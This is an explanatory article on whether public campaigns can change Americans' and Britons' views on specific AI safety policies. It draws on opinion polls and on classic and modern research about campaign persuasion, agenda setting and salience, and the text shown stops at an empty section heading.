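# Whether public campaigns can change people's views on specific AI safety policies

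## General worry, policy positions and how a campaign's effect is measured

Public campaigns on artificial intelligence (AI) safety try to win people over to particular rules for advanced AI, or to turn people against them. Advocacy groups, AI companies and political organisations run such campaigns. Most people in the United States already say that AI worries them, but researchers who study persuasion disagree about whether a campaign can turn that worry into support for a specific rule.

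In a September 2026 poll for the news outlet Politico, more Americans saw a risk that AI would destroy humanity than supported pausing its development. The London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Politico wrote, in a passage quoted by Common Dreams, that "63% of Americans say AI could destroy humanity one day". According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), that figure combines the 17% who called this outcome "almost certain", the 20% who saw a significant risk and the 26% who saw a moderate one. By comparison, 48% favoured pausing the development of more advanced models and 31% favoured continuing. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) adds that 22% did not know. At least 15% of respondents therefore saw a moderate or greater risk but did not choose the pause. The gap appeared among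 both main candidates' voters from the 2024 presidential election, with 70% of Kamala Harris's voters seeing such a risk and 58% backing a pause, compared with 60% and 44% of Donald Trump's.

### Four things a campaign can change

General worry is a feeling that AI is dangerous or moving too fast, not tied to any particular rule. In an October 2026 survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% said AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten called it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). Although the second answer mentions the government, people can give it without supporting any specific law.

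A policy position is support for or opposition to one named measure, such as the pause that 48% supported. Researchers can measure it separately from worry. The survey in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people to place AI on a scale from 1 (always an opportunity) to 7 (always a risk), and asked separately how far they agreed that AI "requires regulation". Even the regulation question doesn't measure a policy position, because two people who agree that AI requires regulation can want opposite laws.

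Salience is how highly people rank an issue against others. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument. In the poll, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A campaign that doubled that 6% would change something politicians notice, even if it changed no one's opinion on licensing or testing.

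Action covers signing, donating, voting and contacting a representative. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause their largest experiments for six months. The Sentience Institute, a research group, counts more than 33,700 signatures, but this total does not show how many signatories the letter persuaded and how many already agreed with it. Getting people who already agree to act is called mobilisation. Opinion surveys seldom measure behaviour. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) reviewed 189 studies and found that 88% of the questions concerned what people know or believe and 7% concerned behaviour. They also warn that someone's support for or opposition to a use of AI does not reveal how much that attitude will affect their political behaviour.

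### The policies at issue

The measures that campaigns promote or fight differ a good deal in how much they would demand.

- Testing before release would require a check for dangerous abilities before the public gets a model. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute (2026), a think tank that favours caution, asked voters about tests by government experts for national-security risks. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) asked whether companies should have to prove their systems safe, a much heavier burden.
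- Incident reporting would oblige companies to tell a public body when a system causes serious harm or nearly does.
- A licensing agency would be a government body whose permission a company needed before training or selling the most powerful models. Pollsters often ask a weaker question, whether a federal agency should regulate AI at all. In July 2023, 56% of voters said yes and 14% said no, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023).
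- Liability would let people whom an AI system harms recover damages from its developer. Under strict liability they would not have to prove that the developer was careless.
- A pause would halt work on more advanced models for a fixed time or until developers met set conditions. Some versions go wider: Common Dreams quotes William Lawrence, a Democratic candidate for Congress in Michigan, who wants data-centre construction to stop as well.
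- A ban on superintelligence would prohibit AI that far surpasses human abilities, with no end date. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill to this effect in September 2026.
- Federal override of state laws, or preemption, would stop the states from making or enforcing their own AI rules. According to Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks*, the Senate rejected a ten-year version in 2025, and a Republican congressman then introduced a temporary one.

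Preemption is the odd one out, because safety campaigners mostly want to defeat it. A campaign against it succeeds when opposition rises.

### Answers made up on the spot

Few people have had any reason to form a view on strict liability for AI developers, but they answer pollsters anyway. The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that large parts of an electorate "simply do not have meaningful beliefs" even on issues that politicians have fought over for years. His evidence came from asking the same Americans the same questions again two and four years later. On some issues, their answers changed almost as if at random. According to the biographical article *Philip Converse*, he named such views "non-attitudes" in a 1970 essay.

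Christopher Achen objected in 1975 that most people do hold stable views and that vague questions make those views look unstable. In *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1987) offered a different explanation for why typically only about half of the public gives the same answer when interviewed again after a few months. They proposed that people hold a mix of partly conflicting ideas and put together an answer from them when asked. They tested this using a survey in which 457 people were interviewed in May 1987, and 360 of them again in June, about what went through their minds on three domestic issues. Almost everyone had something relevant to say, which suggests that people don't make up answers from nothing. Over the two interviews, about two-thirds gave at least one reason on each side of the same issue.

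Those issues, including government services and a guaranteed standard of living, had been in American politics for decades, so applying the research to AI policy is an inference, though a plausible one. It affects how to interpret a campaign's results. If Converse is right, a message may easily change an answer that meant little to begin with. If Achen is right, the answer reflects a real opinion, which should be harder to change. If Zaller and Feldman are right, a message could change someone's answer on a pause merely by bringing job losses to mind ahead of medical research, even if the person learns nothing new.

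Question wording can do the same without any campaign. In the Sentience Institute's 2023 survey, 71% supported government regulation that slows AI development, yet 37% opposed it when the question asked about opposition instead. These figures add up to 108%, so if both come from the same respondents, at least 8% agreed with both a statement and its opposite. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) uses a common remedy, averaging several items after flipping the scale of the opposing one. This only partly corrects the problem, because someone who answers 6 out of 7 to everything scores 6 on the two supportive items and 2 on the flipped one, for an average of about 4.7, which is still above the neutral 4.

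The options a poll offers also affect the answers. The Politico poll asked people to choose between pausing because AI is "good enough" and continuing because advanced AI could bring large benefits. Within days, YouGov asked 2,051 adults a different question, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that very few wanted AI stopped completely and that people preferred to slow it down. Someone who wants slower development has no obvious answer to pick when the options are pausing and continuing. Presenting a trade-off has a similar effect. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) found that fewer than 6% disagreed with any of a set of requirements, including one that schools disclose when AI evaluates students. But 25% chose minimal regulation to promote innovation when the alternative was strict regulation because of AI's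 risks.

Polls on federal override of state AI laws seem almost to contradict each other. In early 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked whether the federal government or the states should take the lead in regulating AI, and 52% chose the federal government, 15% the states and 33% "not sure". But in AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), only 16% would preempt state AI laws, the lowest support for any proposal it tested. The questions differ, since the federal government could take the lead without cancelling state laws, and the institute has a side in the dispute. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, from December 2025, reports a poll that offered more choices of regulator, in which 28% chose the tech industry itself, 26% state governments and 24% Congress. A campaign could cite whichever of these numbers suited it, but none of them measures what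 people would think after hearing an argument.

### How researchers measure an effect

To measure a message's effect, researchers need to know what people would have answered without it. They estimate this from a control group of similar people who did not get the message. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, including in ways nobody thought to measure.

A survey experiment measures a message's effect by varying the wording of a questionnaire. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked AI researchers and members of the public to imagine working at a company and coming to believe that its largest model had subjective experience. One version of the scenario mentioned safeguards, another mentioned their absence, and a third was a control. Comparing support for the project across the versions isolates the effect of the wording. The same design can test an argument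 about licensing. Its weakness is that everyone in the treated group sees the message, usually with full attention, and answers a moment later.

In a field experiment, people receive the message as they would in a real campaign. A group might post a leaflet on licensing to a random half of 20,000 voters and survey both halves a month later. Many recipients will throw the leaflet away. If one recipient in five reads it and it shifts support among those readers by 5 percentage points, the average effect across all recipients is 1 point, which is closer to what the campaign gets for its money than the effect on readers alone.

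Before-and-after surveys ask the same question at two dates. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeats its core questions from February–March in June–July, with about 1,300 adults each time. This design is the cheapest way to follow opinion across a whole country but the worst at identifying causes, because anything else that happened between the two dates could also have changed the answers. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% to 61% between 2023 and 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Campaigns ran in those years, but there was also a great deal of news about AI, and there is no unexposed population to compare with.

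Researchers mainly report effects in percentage points or standard deviations. A percentage point is the difference between two percentages, so a rise from 50% to 55% is 5 points. Press releases sometimes report the same rise as a 10% increase. A standard deviation measures how widely individual answers spread around their average. If answers on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5 and a message raises the average by 0.3, the effect is 0.2 standard deviations.

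Studies can report support for a policy as an average score on a scale or as the percentage in favour, and the choice affects which changes they can detect. When someone moves from "somewhat support" to "strongly support", the average rises but the percentage in favour does not change. This is reinforcement, in which people hold an existing opinion more firmly. Conversion, in which people change sides, changes both measures, though a 5-point rise in the percentage in favour may mean that 5 people in 100 joined or that 12 joined and 7 left.

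Another difficulty is the ceiling effect, which occurs when support is already so high that it has little room to rise. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% backed independent safety standards for AI companies, so even a perfect campaign could add only 14 points. In a hypothetical experiment on two policies, researchers show a message about each one to 1,000 people and compare their answers with those of 1,000 others who saw no message. Support for a pause is 50% without the message and 55% with it, while support for testing before release is 90% without the message and 91% with it.

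| Yardstick | Pause, 50% to 55% | Testing, 90% to 91% |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in percentage points | 5 | 1 |
| Rise in standard deviations | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Net gain as a share of non-supporters | 10% | 10% |
| Difference that chance alone could produce (95% range) | about ±4.4 points | about ±2.6 points |

The pause message was five times as effective as the testing message by the measure in the first row, and about three times as effective by the second. The two were equally effective by the third, since each won over a tenth of non-supporters (50 of 500 for the pause and 10 of 100 for testing). The last row shows that the study could distinguish the 5-point rise from chance but not the 1-point rise, which could be misread as evidence that the testing message failed. The tenth of people who do not support testing also probably include a higher proportion of firm opponents than the half who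 do not support a pause, so winning over one in ten of them may be harder.

### Four views of what campaigns do

Research on media and persuasion offers four main answers to what a campaign can change. The oldest is that campaigns mostly reinforce existing opinions and rarely convert anyone. Another is that they mainly lead people who already favour a rule to rank the issue higher or act on it. Some researchers expect more conversion on unfamiliar policies, where people have few fixed opinions to defend. The fourth answer is that people take their policy positions from parties and leaders, so a campaign moves opinion mainly when it changes what those leaders say.

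## The view that campaigns mostly reinforce existing opinions

Defenders of the minimal effects thesis argue that people's existing party ties, jobs, friends and media habits limit how much a campaign can change their views. If a campaign promotes an AI licensing agency, someone who distrusts government will probably miss the advertisement, misread it, forget it within days, or hear a friend criticize it. Someone who already wanted a licensing agency will watch it and agree a little more firmly. Campaigns therefore spend much of their money on people who already agree with them.

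### Erie County, 1940

The view that campaigns mostly reinforce existing opinions grew out of a study of Erie County, Ohio, during the 1940 presidential race between Franklin Roosevelt and Wendell Willkie. Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet wanted to watch voters make up their minds, and they published the results in 1944 as *The People's Choice*. They selected 2,400 residents and divided them into four groups of 600. They interviewed one group, the panel, every month from May to November. They interviewed members of the other groups only once more each, to check whether repeated questioning was changing the panel's answers.

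A panel survey interviews the same people repeatedly, so it can detect changes that polls of different people miss. If a tenth of voters switch from Roosevelt to Willkie while another tenth switch the other way, separate polls will show no change, but a panel will show that a fifth of voters switched.

The researchers also predicted which party each person would favor based on economic status, religion, and whether the person lived in town or in the country, since well-off rural Protestants usually voted Republican and poorer urban Catholics usually voted Democratic. They then compared these predictions with what people said in May and in October.

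| Change between May and October | Share of voters |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement: had a preference in May and kept it | 53% |
| Activation: undecided in May, then chose the side their background suggested | 14% |
| Conversion: went over to the other side | 8% |
| Everyone else, including people who wavered or showed no effect | 25% |

Lazarsfeld and his colleagues thought that activation happened in steps. The campaign raised people's interest, and interested people looked at more campaign material. They mostly picked material that fitted their background, then settled on the vote an observer could have predicted in May. About two-thirds of those who backed one party throughout also saw and heard more of their own side's material than the other's.

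The 53% is best read as a maximum. The researchers counted people as reinforced if their intention stayed the same, but someone who ignored the campaign would also have kept the same intention, and Erie County had no group of voters unreached by the campaign to compare with. The 8% is also best read as a maximum, because some voters may have changed sides over the war after France fell to Germany in June 1940. Lowery and De Fleur add in *Milestones in Mass Communication Research* that later critics tied the Erie County study's general conclusions to its time and place.

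A conversion rate of 8% is not obviously minimal either. If every convert had switched in the same direction, the gap between the candidates would have shifted by 16 points.

### Klapper's account of why persuasion fails

Joseph Klapper, a sociologist who later ran social research at the broadcaster CBS, gathered two decades of such findings in *The Effects of Mass Communication* (1960). He argued that the media do not ordinarily change opinions by themselves, and that they act alongside other influences, which usually favour what a person already thinks.

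He began with selective exposure, people's tendency to see more of what suits their existing views and interests. In 1947 and 1948, civic groups in Cincinnati spent six months promoting the United Nations through newspapers, radio, schools and clubs. Shirley Star and Helen Hughes surveyed residents before and after, and found that their knowledge of the organisation had barely changed. The campaign had mostly reached residents who were already interested in world affairs.

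A message that reaches people may still fail because of selective perception, in which they interpret it to fit their existing opinions. Eunice Cooper and Marie Jahoda reported in 1947 on cartoons about a "Mr Biggott", whose prejudices were meant to look absurd. Prejudiced viewers often missed the satire, and some thought the cartoons supported their views.

Selective retention is the tendency to remember more of what agrees with one's existing opinions. Jerome Levine and Gardner Murphy had students read passages for and against the Soviet Union and tested their recall over several weeks. Both pro-communist and anti-communist students remembered more of the passage that favoured their side. Later attempts to find this pattern gave mixed results, so selective retention is probably the weakest part of Klapper's account.

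People are less willing to change their minds when doing so could hurt their standing in a group. In a 1952 experiment, Harold Kelley and Edmund Volkart had an outsider criticise woodcraft and camping to troops of Boy Scouts. The boys who most valued being Scouts were the least inclined to agree with him. An AI engineer whose colleagues all think licensing is foolish is in a similar position, however good an advertisement for licensing may be.

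The remaining influence Klapper identified was conversation with other people. Lazarsfeld's team had noticed that Erie County residents talked about the election more than they followed it in the media. About a fifth of the panel said they had recently tried to win someone over or had been asked for advice. The researchers called these people opinion leaders and proposed a two-step flow, in which ideas pass from the media to opinion leaders and from them to everyone else. Since opinion leaders tend to resemble the people around them, they mostly pass on what their group will accept.

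A campaign's combined effect can be small even if no single filter is strong. Suppose 1,000 people oppose an AI licensing agency and a campaign releases a film supporting the agency. If 200 of the opponents see the film, half of those understand it as intended, and half of those remember the argument a month later, 50 people are left. If friends talk 40 of them out of supporting the agency, the campaign has converted 10 people, or 1% of the opponents.

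Klapper still expected the media to convert people when the usual filters were inactive, or when those filters pushed towards change, as they do when someone's friends or union adopt a new position. He also thought the media could be highly effective at creating opinions on new issues, because people had no existing opinion to defend. Once formed, such an opinion would make them more resistant to the opposing argument.

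Klapper's exception for new issues matters a great deal for AI policy, because it implies that a campaign might create many of the opinions it wants on a measure as unfamiliar as strict liability. But the exception applies only if people don't connect the issue to something they already have opinions about. Federal licensing agencies have a long history in American politics, so a voter who has disliked federal agencies for thirty years doesn't need to form a new opinion about one for AI.

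### Audiences who choose their media

In *A New Era of Minimal Effects?* (2008), Lance Bennett and Shanto Iyengar argued that persuasion was easier when viewers had only a handful of television channels, as they did in Klapper's time. People with no interest in politics sat through the evening news because nothing else was on, and supporters of both parties watched the same broadcasts. With hundreds of channels and the internet, uninterested people can avoid political news, and partisans can pick outlets that agree with them. Bennett and Iyengar concluded that media messages would increasingly reach people who already accepted them.

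Iyengar and Kyu Hahn tested part of the argument by randomly attaching the logos of Fox News, CNN, NPR and the BBC to news headlines. Conservatives and Republicans preferred headlines with the Fox logo, even for some stories about travel and sport. Since the headlines were otherwise the same, the source alone must have attracted these readers.

In 2010, Lance Holbert, Kelly Garrett and Laurel Gleason objected that Bennett and Iyengar treated a change of sides as the only real persuasion, when forming or strengthening an opinion also counts. They also argued that people think harder about material they have chosen, which should produce stronger and longer-lasting attitudes. And they pointed out that people who seek agreeable material don't necessarily avoid the other side. For example, someone who prefers Fox can still come across plenty of criticism of it.

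The last objection weakens the view most, because the filters only block conversion if people miss opposing arguments. The first is partly a dispute about what "persuasion" means. If it includes strengthening an opinion, then campaigns persuade people all the time, and Bennett and Iyengar could accept that without changing any of their predictions about who switches sides.

In Michael Slater's theory of reinforcing spirals (2007), people's opinions influence what they watch and read, which strengthens those opinions, so the effect might build up over time. Suppose a documentary raises someone's worry about AI by 1 point on some scale, and each extra point leads to enough further reading to add another half point. The total increase is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on, or 2 points. If each extra point adds only a tenth of a point, the total is about 1.1. An experiment that ends right after the documentary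 would record 1 point in both cases.

In Slater's theory, contact with people who think differently usually keeps spirals from growing indefinitely. They go furthest in closed groups or among people who feel that their identity is under threat. The theory is hard to test because it allows large effects over several years alongside tiny ones in any single experiment.

### Modern experiments on campaign contact

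Randomised experiments since the late 1990s have included the control group that the Erie County study lacked. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 40 existing field experiments with nine studies of their own. The existing experiments covered mail, telephone calls, home visits, television and online advertising. Contact in the last two months of an American general election changed candidate choice by an average of 0.13 percentage points, or about one voter in 800, with a 95% range from −0.29 to 0.55 points.

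Their own studies tested home visits, which many researchers expected to work best. Working America, a canvassing organisation, ran and paid for the visits, and Kalla and Broockman advised it without pay. It first recruited voters by post to online surveys covering many subjects, so that few would connect the questions with a later visit. Canvassers then gave these voters either a political message or an unrelated one, assigned at random. Only people who had answered the door were invited to follow-up surveys, which kept the two groups comparable. In the political version, canvassers asked which issue mattered most to the voter and explained the candidates' records on it. Across the experiments measured in the last two months of the 2016 race, the pooled effect was −0.005 standard deviations, or about a quarter of a percentage point in the wrong direction.

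Poor canvassing is an unlikely explanation, because the same organisation had raised support for its candidate by about 11 points a week after its visits in the 2015 Democratic primary for mayor of Philadelphia. Every candidate in that race was a Democrat, so voters could not use party to choose between them.

Kalla and Broockman think party labels explain much of the difference. A label tells most voters which candidate they will prefer, and by the last weeks they have also heard the arguments they want to remember. Experiments on ballot measures, which appear without party labels, did find persuasion. Contact months before a general election also often persuaded voters, though the effect usually faded before election day. The evidence from primaries is weaker than Kalla and Broockman suggest. They describe the effects there as clearly significant, but the average of 4.5 points in their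 manuscript has a range from −1.4 to 10.4.

They also discuss three exceptions close to a general election, but warn that all of them could be flukes. In Oregon in 2008, an abortion-rights group surveyed voters and wrote only to those who shared its position. Many did not know that the Republican senator up for re-election disagreed with them, and the letters cut his support by an estimated 3.9 points. These voters learned that an opinion they already held counted against a candidate, but they didn't change their minds about abortion.

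In North Carolina in 2016, Working America's canvassers left a flyer attacking the Republican governor for supporting a law on which bathrooms transgender people could use. Black voters moved towards his Democratic opponent and white voters moved away, a difference that only an experiment revealed. Working America then removed many white voters from its lists. The remaining exception was the presidential race in Ohio, where the organisation also used early results to choose whom to visit. Kalla and Broockman report in a research brief, *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading* (2017), that in one state this kind of targeting produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting by polls and intuition.

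### Modern experiments on advertising

In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) asked whether small average effects hide large effects on particular people. For 29 weeks of the 2016 presidential campaign, they recruited 1,000 or 2,000 Americans at a time and randomly assigned them to watch current campaign advertisements or one for car insurance. They ran 59 experiments on 49 advertisements, with 34,000 people in all. On average, an advertisement moved opinion of the candidate it targeted by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It moved vote intention by 0.7 percentage points, which chance alone could explain.

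The effects did not differ much between attack and positive advertisements, or between battleground states and other states. The researchers estimate that the true effect on vote intention varied across advertisements with a standard deviation of about 2 points. They call this variation small, but it implies that an unusually effective advertisement, two standard deviations above the average, would have an effect of nearly 5 points. However, the evidence that the effects varied at all was weak, so there may be no advertisements that effective. *Errata*, a correction to the article, lists eight numerical errors, none of which changes a conclusion.

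Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026), in *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, tested a large part of a campaign at once. For the six weeks before the 2020 presidential election, Meta replaced all political advertisements in the feeds of randomly chosen participants with other advertisements. The study covered 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. Facebook users in the control group saw an average of 23 political advertisements a week, although half saw about nine or fewer.

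Removing the advertisements had no detectable effect on any of the nine main outcomes, which included political knowledge, turnout, opinion of Trump and the vote itself. The researchers could rule out a change in turnout of more than about 0.7 points. (The article prints "0.0069 percentage points", but its other figures suggest that this is a proportion.)

The table puts the main estimates on a common scale, where 1 point means one voter in 100 switches to the campaign's candidate. Allcott and colleagues counted a switch as two net votes, so their figure here is half the published one. Their figure measures how the advertisements affected people's votes for their own party's candidate.

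| Evidence | Contact tested | Effect on vote, in points | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalla and Broockman, earlier studies | Any contact in the last two months | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| Kalla and Broockman, with their own studies | Visits and calls in the last two months | 0.58 | −0.50 to 1.66 |
| Coppock and colleagues | One or two advertisements | 0.7 | about −0.7 to 2.1 |
| Allcott and colleagues | Six weeks of Facebook advertisements | 1.0 | −0.1 to 2.1 |

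All four ranges include zero, and none goes much above 2 points. But a small effect can still justify the cost of advertising. Allcott and colleagues calculate that their results are compatible with up to 30 net votes per $1,000 of Facebook advertising, while an earlier study of television advertising estimated about six. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) also found little effect from advertisements that appeared more than 1.1 million times, and they say this fits an emerging consensus that persuasion in general elections is limited.

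### Evidence for reinforcement itself

The experiments show that campaigns rarely convert voters in a general election. They give much less support to the thesis's other claim, that campaigns reinforce what people already think.

The Facebook study comes closest to a direct test, because most presidential advertisements went to supporters of the party that paid for them. If the advertisements strengthened party loyalty, removing them should have weakened it a little. The researchers measured how much warmer people felt towards their own party than towards the other, and how closely their views on issues matched their party's. Neither changed detectably, and the results exclude effects larger than 0.043 standard deviations. The point estimate of 1.0 in the table leans towards reinforcement but could easily be due to chance.

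The 2016 advertising experiments offer mixed support for this view. Democrats who saw a pro-Democratic advertisement moved by 0.11 points on the five-point scale, while pro-Republican advertisements had no clear effect on them, which is consistent with reinforcement. Republicans, however, responded about equally to advertisements from either side, and neither response was distinguishable from zero. Kalla and Broockman looked for signs that canvassing brought wavering partisans back to their party and found none, though they say their tests were probably too weak to detect such an effect.

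A defender of this view could answer that the reinforcement had already happened, because six weeks before a presidential election most partisans are about as firm as they will ever be (a ceiling effect). That may well be true, but it makes the reinforcement claim hard to test in the period when campaigns spend the most.

### Gitlin's objection

In *Media Sociology* (1978), Todd Gitlin argued that this whole line of research was measuring the wrong thing. He attacked what he called the dominant paradigm, Lazarsfeld's search for "specific, measurable, short-term, individual" effects. Researchers looked for people who had changed their minds within weeks, found few, and concluded that the media mattered little. Gitlin replied that keeping opinions as they are can be a form of power. The media also influence what counts as a political question and which answers seem reasonable, and they do so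 over years and for everyone at once. A study that compares individuals over one summer will miss these effects.

Gitlin also reexamined the evidence for the two-step flow. Elihu Katz and Lazarsfeld had interviewed about 800 women in Decatur, Illinois, and published the results in 1955 as *Personal Influence*. The women could not recall any personal contact behind more than half of their changes of opinion on public affairs. Gitlin argued that, at least for politics, the data left more room for direct media influence than the theory did.

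His criticism applies well to AI. Decades of films about hostile machines probably did more to shape general worry about AI than any advertisement since 2023, and no experiment could measure their effect by withholding them from half the population. A campaign that made "Should anyone be allowed to build superintelligence?" an ordinary political question would have achieved something even if no one's answer had changed yet.

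Defenders of the older research have two good replies. First, campaigners promise short-term change. A group that asks donors for money to pass a testing bill this year is claiming that it can move opinion this year, so it is fair to measure opinion this year. Second, a slow influence on everyone leaves no comparison group, which makes it very hard to prove or disprove. Gitlin shows that small effects in experiments do not establish that the media are weak, but he does not show that the media are strong.

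### From candidates to AI policies

Almost all the modern evidence concerns candidates with party labels, and Kalla and Broockman's explanation for the near-zero average effect depends on those labels. Party divides opinion on AI rules far less sharply than it divides votes, as the Politico poll on a pause showed. Their theory therefore predicts that a campaign for a pause could persuade people, at least until the parties take clearer sides. They also note that opinions on issues seem to behave differently from choices between candidates. Applying their average to AI policy would be a mistake and would contradict their own explanation.

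Klapper's reasoning is a more useful guide because it distinguishes between policies. People should be hardest to convert on measures they connect to an old dispute, such as the creation of a new federal agency. They should be easier to convert on strict liability or incident reporting, where fewer of them have an existing opinion to defend. No experiment described here compares the two kinds of measure, so this remains a prediction.

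The North Carolina flyer suggests that averages can also hide opposing effects. Suppose an advertisement for licensing raises support by 4 points among the two-thirds of people who worry about AI and lowers it by 8 points among everyone else. The average effect is zero, even though the two groups have moved apart. Reinforcement could produce this pattern, and a poll that reports only the total would miss it. But the 2016 advertising experiments found no large opposing effects behind their small averages, and other research has found that different groups usually move in the same direction.

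Selective exposure is probably the part of the thesis that applies best to AI. Few voters rank AI among their top issues, so most people have little reason to watch a film about testing standards. Like AI policy, the Cincinnati campaign had no party label, and it failed because the people it most needed to reach paid no attention. A survey experiment would not have revealed this problem, because everyone in it sees the message.

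Campaigns also select their audiences, and on Facebook in 2020 they largely chose to talk to their own side. Of the presidential advertisements that the control group saw, 46% asked for donations and 26% tried to persuade. Advertisers used data they had supplied to target about 62% of all political advertisements, and undecided people saw fewer of them than people who had made up their minds. An AI safety group that sends its advertisements to its mailing list will also mostly reach people who agree with it, whether or not others could be persuaded.

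## The view that campaigns change priorities and action more than positions

Sending advertisements mainly to people who already agree wastes money if the aim is to convert opponents, but it makes more sense if the aim is to get supporters to rank an issue higher or act on it. Researchers who emphasise these effects can accept that campaigns rarely change people's positions. They think a campaign can still change the law, because politicians pay more attention to the issues that voters raise and act on than to poll answers about a bill few people have heard of.

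### Agenda setting and priming

Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw introduced the term agenda setting in a 1972 article about the 1968 presidential campaign. They asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which problems the government should concentrate on. They then measured how much local newspapers, national magazines and television news covered five issues, including foreign policy and civil rights. The issues with the most coverage were also the ones voters named most often, with a correlation of about 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect match.

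That number rests on only five issues, so it is less impressive than it looks. It also doesn't show that the coverage caused the concern. Editors may have covered what their readers already worried about, or a riot may have made law and order a topic in both the news and people's conversations.

Shanto Iyengar and Donald Kinder addressed this problem with the experiments in *News That Matters* (1987). They paid residents of New Haven, Connecticut, to watch the evening news every day for a week. The researchers edited recordings of real broadcasts so that some viewers saw extra stories about one problem, such as weak national defence, and others saw none. Viewers rated the importance of several national problems before and after the week. Among those who saw the defence stories, defence rose from sixth place to second. Inflation did not rise further because viewers already put it at the top.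 Each experiment had only a few dozen participants, but similar results for other problems make it unlikely that the effect was due to chance.

The same experiments also found an effect the researchers called priming, in which attention to an issue changes how much weight it gets when people judge a politician. Suppose a voter gives a president 2 out of 10 on defence and 8 out of 10 on the economy. If both count equally, the overall rating is 5. If a week of defence stories makes defence count for three-quarters of the judgement, the rating falls to 3.5, even though the voter's score for each issue has not changed. In New Haven, viewers who had seen defence stories relied more on Jimmy Carter's defence record when they judged him overall. The effect was weaker among people who said they knew a lot about politics.

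Priming matters for AI policy because a campaign could hurt a governor who vetoed a testing bill even if the campaign persuaded no one to support testing. But Gabriel Lenz argued in 2009 that much apparent priming comes from people learning where their preferred candidate stands and adopting that position. If he is right, some of the evidence for this view is really evidence that positions change.

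### Randomising the news

People who agree to watch television for researchers pay more attention than people at home. In *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* (2017), Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White avoided this problem by persuading 48 mostly small American news outlets to let them decide when certain stories would run. A few outlets at a time prepared articles on the same policy area, such as immigration or climate. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks that they expected to be similar, then randomly chose one for the articles and used the other as the control.

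The articles led to 13,166 extra posts on Twitter about the policy area over the week. That is 62.7% of one day's normal volume, which implies about 21,000 posts on a normal day and an increase of roughly a tenth over the whole week. The balance of opinion in the posts also moved towards the side the articles favoured, but only by about 2 percentage points. Some people may have changed their minds, or people who already agreed with the articles may have posted more often. A count of posts can't distinguish these explanations.

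This is strong evidence that a few coordinated articles can get a subject discussed nationally. It is weaker evidence that they make the public consider the subject more important, because people who post about politics are an unusual minority and may have posted about it without ranking it any higher.

*Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, a British experiment, measured salience more directly. It collected every mainstream news article on disruptive environmental protests over two years and drew 100 at random, favouring those with more readers. It then compared 2,573 people who had just read one of the articles with 649 who had not. Issue salience was higher among the readers. However, someone who has just read about an environmental protest may mention the environment because it is fresh in their mind, and may not do so a week later.

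### The argument for AI campaigns

AI fits this view well because most people already support rules for it but few treat it as a priority. In the United States, 86% backed safety standards in the Quinnipiac poll, but only 6% in The Argument's poll named AI among their top two issues. In Britain, a 2026 King's College London survey with a general sample of 2,000 people found that two-thirds of the public want AI companies closely regulated even if that slows development, according to ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI*. Diffusion.Au's *UK AI Compass*, based on focus groups and a survey of 2,774 British adults, claims that the public "has already made up its mind on AI".

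*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that when few voters care about an issue, lobbyists and officials mostly settle it among themselves, and the technology industry has plenty of lobbyists. Politicians have more reason to follow public opinion once enough people are paying attention. The paper cites earlier campaigns on civil rights, climate and guns, where public attention helped put the issue on the political agenda.

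An example shows why campaigners might prefer to make an issue matter more to voters rather than change their positions on it. Suppose 700 of 1,000 voters favour mandatory testing and 300 oppose it, and 6% of each side will choose a candidate based on this issue. The table shows how many voters on each side would do so after different campaigns.

| Campaign | Supporters voting on the issue | Opponents voting on the issue | Advantage for testing |
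|---|---|---|---|
| No campaign | 42 | 18 | 24 |
| Converts 20 opponents | 43 | 17 | 26 |
| Doubles the share among supporters | 84 | 18 | 66 |
| Doubles the share on both sides | 84 | 36 | 48 |

Raising the issue's salience matters far more than converting 20 opponents, because few of the converts will vote on the issue. This is true even if raising salience also draws opponents' attention to the issue. The advantage is smaller for a measure that divides people more evenly, such as a pause. It could disappear if opponents care much more than supporters, as people whose jobs depend on AI companies might.

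Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, makes a similar argument about action. Its funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, describes a "mobilization gap" between the many people who worry about AI and the few who join a campaign, contact a politician or protest. Campaigners disagree mostly about which message would close this gap.

### The Seismic Foundation's message test

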